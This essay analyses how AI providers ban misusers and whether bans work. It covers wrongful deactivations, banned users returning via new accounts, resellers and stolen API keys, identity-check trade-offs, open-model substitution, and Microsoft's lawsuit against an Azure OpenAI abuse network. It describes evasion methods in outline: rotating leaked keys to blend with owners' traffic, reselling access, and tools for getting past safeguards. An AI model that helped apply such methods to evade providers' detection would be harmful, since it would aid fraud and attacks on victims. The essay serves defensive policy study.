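Approval doesn't guarantee that an account will stay open. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says the company deactivated their account in late June even though it had approved them for Trusted Access for Cyber. They say they had been doing the same verified security work for weeks or months. Another user, who also claims to have passed the cyber checks, reports a sudden ban.

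One person in the thread later got an account back, with an email from OpenAI saying the account had been "incorrectly deactivated". They complained that their paid subscription had disappeared. A staff member had earlier said the company was investigating the bans but gave no cause. These are only users' reports, and some people in the thread suspected a billing fault, so the bans may have had nothing to do with the security work.

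OpenAI acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Daybreak Blue access, and it apologised. Those users kept their ordinary accounts but had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also warns that approved users will still run into some blocks.

A company can't exempt approved users from suspension, because one of them may misuse the access or have their account stolen. But it can make sure that reviewers see the approval, and the work it covers, before they close the account. A reviewer would then know that a tester approved to analyse malware is allowed to upload it. The approval would not cover using the same account to write scam messages to pensioners about unpaid fines.

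## Keeping banned users out and judging whether bans work

Even when a company bans the right person, that person may soon be using the same model again, or a similar one. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. Banned users have four main ways back:

| Way back | What the provider can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
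| A new account | Link it to the old one, or check the user's identity and payment details | Honest people share devices and addresses, and criminals use other people's details |
| Resold access | Forbid resale and close the reseller's accounts | The reseller can open more accounts, and the provider can't see who its customers are |
| A stolen API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) | Cancel the key and warn its owner | Misuse can look like the owner's own traffic |
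| Another model | Share information with the company that runs it | No company can ban someone from a model they have downloaded |

### New accounts and resellers

Free accounts are easy to replace. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts in 16 single-user organisations. People who ran influence operations also switched between accounts, used foreign phone numbers and hid their locations.

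To find banned users who return, providers look for anything the old and new accounts have in common. Anthropic discovered a second group of accounts belonging to a Chinese surveillance operation because the group shared infrastructure with the first. In another Chinese case, two of three related operations connected through the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. That alone would be weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated people may use one VPN. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence, though members of a family may use the same card.

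Companies also learn about banned users from each other and from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic also gives other companies technical details that could help them recognise the people it bans. But if those companies ban people based on such a report alone, one company's mistake could shut someone out of several chatbots. Each company should investigate an account when it receives a shared report, and ban the user only if its own records support the accusation.

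Resellers make linking much harder because their customers don't need accounts with the provider. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval. But a large reseller can keep operating after many of its accounts are banned. According to Fortune, one network used for distillation ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread its requests across different keys and cloud providers.

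Buying from a reseller is risky for the customer too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some honest people buy resold access because it is cheap or because the provider doesn't serve their country. A public warning about these thefts may deter them more than a rule they have never read.

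### Stolen keys

People suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued to attack a non-profit. Three weeks was a long time to leave a key working, because in other attacks the group needed only a few hours to get from first access to stealing data in bulk.

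A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and related organisations. The activist's software searched public files for keys that companies had exposed by accident, then rotated between them so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Someone who uses a stolen key pays nothing for the model, and the provider's records attribute the requests to the key's owner.

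Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own. The account holder is therefore a victim, and a ban could take its product offline. The provider should cancel the key, tell the owner and let them create a new one. If a platform attaches a safety identifier to every request, the provider is more likely to notice the theft, because requests with no identifier, or with one the platform never issued, would stand out. Platforms can also set a spending limit to reduce the bill, though this won't stop a careful thief.

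### What identity checks cost

A provider could make new accounts harder to open by asking everyone for an identity document. Anthropic and OpenAI currently ask this of some users, such as applicants for trusted access.

The most obvious drawback of checking every user's identity is the loss of anonymity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, violent partners and immigration problems, and some would not ask if the company had a copy of their passport. A leak or a government request could then link their names to everything they had written. The danger is greatest for dissidents. Anthropic's September report describes Iranian and Chinese security agencies compiling files on political opponents, and such agencies would find a list of chatbot users and their conversations very useful.

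Requiring a valid document or bank card would also shut out people who have neither, including refugees, many teenagers and people who have just left an abusive home without their papers.

Criminals can often pass identity checks. One attacker in Anthropic's report used automated software to pass these checks on financial exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later. The attacker also sent victims to copies of real verification pages. The victims completed a genuine check while the attacker captured their documents and took over the verified session. If AI companies asked every user for identity documents, criminals' fake requests would look more normal.

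A provider can avoid much of this loss by checking only accounts that appear to be linked to a ban. The table uses invented numbers for a service with a million sign-ups, including 2,000 from returning banned users. In this example, the check stops 80% of the returning users it covers, and 3% of honest people give up or can't pass.

| | Check everyone | Check only accounts linked to a ban |
|---|---|---|
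| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Returning banned users among them | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Returning users stopped | 1,600 | 1,440 |
| Honest people lost | 29,940 | 246 |

Checking everyone stops 160 more banned users but loses nearly 30,000 more honest ones. The result depends on the company being able to link 90% of returning users to their old accounts, which is optimistic. Professional criminals are the most likely to leave no link, so the users the company misses may be the most dangerous. That could justify stricter checks for the most capable models, but it is a weak reason to require a passport for everyday uses such as getting help with a recipe.

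The company can also keep less data by having an outside service check the user's identity document and return only a code, which would be the same if the person tried again. The company could then recognise a banned user without knowing their name, although the outside service would still have to protect or delete the documents.

### Other models

A banned user may be able to switch to other tools instead of coming back. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Criminals could also buy jailbroken models and AI hacking services on underground markets.

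How much a banned user loses depends on the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses. A ban from the leading models would therefore have been a much greater loss to someone looking for new flaws than to someone using known methods.

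Most attackers seem to belong to the second group. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that basic security measures would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

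The NCSC didn't say how many of these attackers had lost an account with a major provider. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheaper, so the warning isn't evidence that bans are driving people to other models. But it shows that people without access to ChatGPT or Claude can carry out serious attacks, so companies that could be targets need to fix their own weaknesses however well AI providers enforce their rules.

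Anthropic's largest study of banned hackers, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), can't settle this question either. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares their behaviour with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the results in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Of the banned accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to move through networks they had already entered.

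These figures describe what people did before Anthropic banned them. The 832 accounts are only some of those it banned, and Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose others. The firm takes an 8.6% fall in the use of Claude for phishing messages as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious work, but they may have taken their phishing to another model.

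### When a ban comes too late

Mali's state intelligence service uses a surveillance system called Lakana 360 to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in Bamako built it with a single Claude subscription. The system can produce a file on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires for some of the records.

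Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to code, but the system kept running because it used models on the service's own computers. The consultant may find it harder to repair or extend the system without Claude, or may already have switched to another coding model.

In June 2026, Anthropic caught a similar project earlier in its development when it banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the vendor's surveillance process against real people.

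A ban therefore does more damage to an operation that needs the model every day than to one that needed it only to build something and has already finished. Losing its accounts, for example, would have stopped the dating-app studio's personas from sending messages until the studio connected them to another model. For projects like the one in Mali, a provider has to detect the misuse during development, when the requests often look like ordinary programming.

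### What a ban can still achieve

Most banned users are not intelligence services, and even a small obstacle can stop people who don't care much about getting past it. Someone who pastes jailbreaks into a chatbot out of boredom may not bother to open another account, and if they do, they have at least had to make a deliberate choice.

A professional has to spend time or money to return. They may have to replace accounts, pay a reseller, or move their software to another model and test it again. Stolen keys are a partial exception, because someone who used to pay for Claude may end up using it for free. But they have to find a new key whenever an owner notices the theft, and each theft is another crime that police can investigate.

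A ban can also keep someone away from the strongest models, which are often the hardest to replace. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The criminal stole some customers' keys but never reached the model. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Criminals clearly want the best models and don't always get them, although Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and safeguards probably deserve more of the credit than bans.

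Investigating an account before banning it can teach a company how an operation works. Anthropic says it uses what it learns to improve its detection systems and passes information to the authorities and other companies. A longer investigation may produce evidence that helps the company find related accounts, but the user continues to harm people in the meantime. If victims are losing money every day, the company should usually ban the account at once and investigate from the records it already has.

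A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. If a fraudster moves from ChatGPT to a model on their own computer, OpenAI can no longer warn a bank or messaging service about their new scams. This is a reason to share information when banning the user, but not a good reason to leave the account open.

### Taking violators to court

A provider can also sue, and it can claim breach of contract if the user agreed to its terms. It would gain little by suing someone who used a free account to get a rude joke, because it would have to show a loss and the lawyers would cost far more than any likely award. Contract claims make more sense against people who open hundreds of accounts to resell what they get.

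Microsoft brought such a claim in 2026, in a case about software certificates rather than AI. According to internetcases, Microsoft alleged that two people had created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold the certificates to criminals who used them to disguise malware. An AI provider could bring a similar claim against a reseller that opened accounts under false names.

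A person who uses a stolen key may never have agreed to the provider's terms, so the provider has to rely on laws other than contract law. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of selling access to its Azure OpenAI Service, along with tools for getting past the safeguards. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as 19 December. The case was secret until January 2025. In February, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

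Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen customer keys and custom software to generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Its claims don't include breach of contract.

| Claim | What it covers, in simple terms |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into a computer system without permission |
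| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting round technical locks on copyrighted software |
| Lanham Act | Misuse of trademarks and false descriptions |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running an organisation through a pattern of crime |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | Interfering with someone else's property, here its computers |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | Wrongly disrupting someone else's contract |

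The US Copyright Office has said that jailbreak prompts don't by themselves break the rule against bypassing technical locks. Microsoft's case also involves stolen keys and software built to get around its protections, so a win for Microsoft would not necessarily make ordinary jailbreaking illegal.

Microsoft also sued three users whom it accused of getting in without permission, even though, as far as it could tell, they had generated nothing that broke its terms. The company dropped its claims against another person, in Illinois, to avoid complications if there were also a criminal case.

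The court authorised Microsoft to seize a website that it considered essential to the scheme. Microsoft obtained this early order before it had publicly named the four people, and the order doesn't settle whether they broke the law. The lawsuit also produced information. TechTarget reports that suspected members of the group emailed Microsoft's lawyers and blamed one another.

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft said it wanted to stop the defendants, dismantle their operation and deter others. It now says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that it seized the domains the group used to sell access, and that it cut off the group's income. It gives no figures for the group's sales before or after the seizure, and no evidence of whether the group's customers went elsewhere.

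Lawsuits are slower than bans. Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in late July 2024 and sued almost five months later. Money may also be hard to collect from defendants in several countries. But a court order can take down a reseller's website, which a model provider can't do by closing accounts. Criminal penalties sometimes follow. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced several of the group's members to two or three years in prison.

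In summarizing its response to the misuse described in its September report, Anthropic mentions disruption, better safeguards and shared intelligence, but no lawsuits. Suing makes the most sense when a company can identify people who sell access to many others, since one case may then affect all their customers.

### How to tell whether bans work

A company that bans more accounts may be catching more people, or it may be banning the same people more often. If *L* is the number of days an account lasts before the company bans it, and *R* is the number of days until the user gets back in, then:

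bans per 30 days = 30 / (L + R)

share of time with access = L / (L + R)

The table applies this to one persistent user.

| Days each account lasts | Days until the user returns | Bans in 30 days | Days with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the company bans the user 30 times and achieves almost nothing, while in the third it does far better with only two bans. The last two rows have the same number of bans, but the user has three times as much access in one as in the other. So the ban totals Anthropic publishes can't show whether its enforcement is improving, even if every ban is correct.

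A much more useful measure would be how soon banned users return, how long their new accounts last, and how much harm they do with them. For example, a company could publish the share of banned fraudsters it finds again within 30 days and the typical number of requests they send before it detects them. It should report different kinds of misuse separately, because a bored teenager and a scam network will return at very different rates.

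These figures also have a weakness, because a company can only count the returns it detects. If a banned user comes back through a reseller and nobody notices, the ban looks like a success. A company that got worse at linking accounts would seem to have fewer returning users.

To correct for this, the company could hire testers to break the rules in a harmless way, accept a ban and then try to return. If it caught only 30 of 100 testers, its count of real returns would probably be far too low. It could also buy access from resellers to identify the accounts they use and track their prices. Rising prices would suggest that bans were making access scarcer, though they could also mean that more people wanted to buy.

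The best evidence would come from outside the company, because banning scammers is meant to protect victims. Messaging services and banks could check whether complaints about a scam network fell after the ban and stayed down. If the scammers switched to an open model and carried on, complaints would hardly change.

Microsoft says that seizing the infrastructure of a group in Vietnam, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale, cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. This figure comes closer to showing whether enforcement works than a count of bans does, because it measures a change in the problem rather than the amount of work Microsoft did. But Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted, and some of the buyers may have moved to fake accounts on other companies' services.
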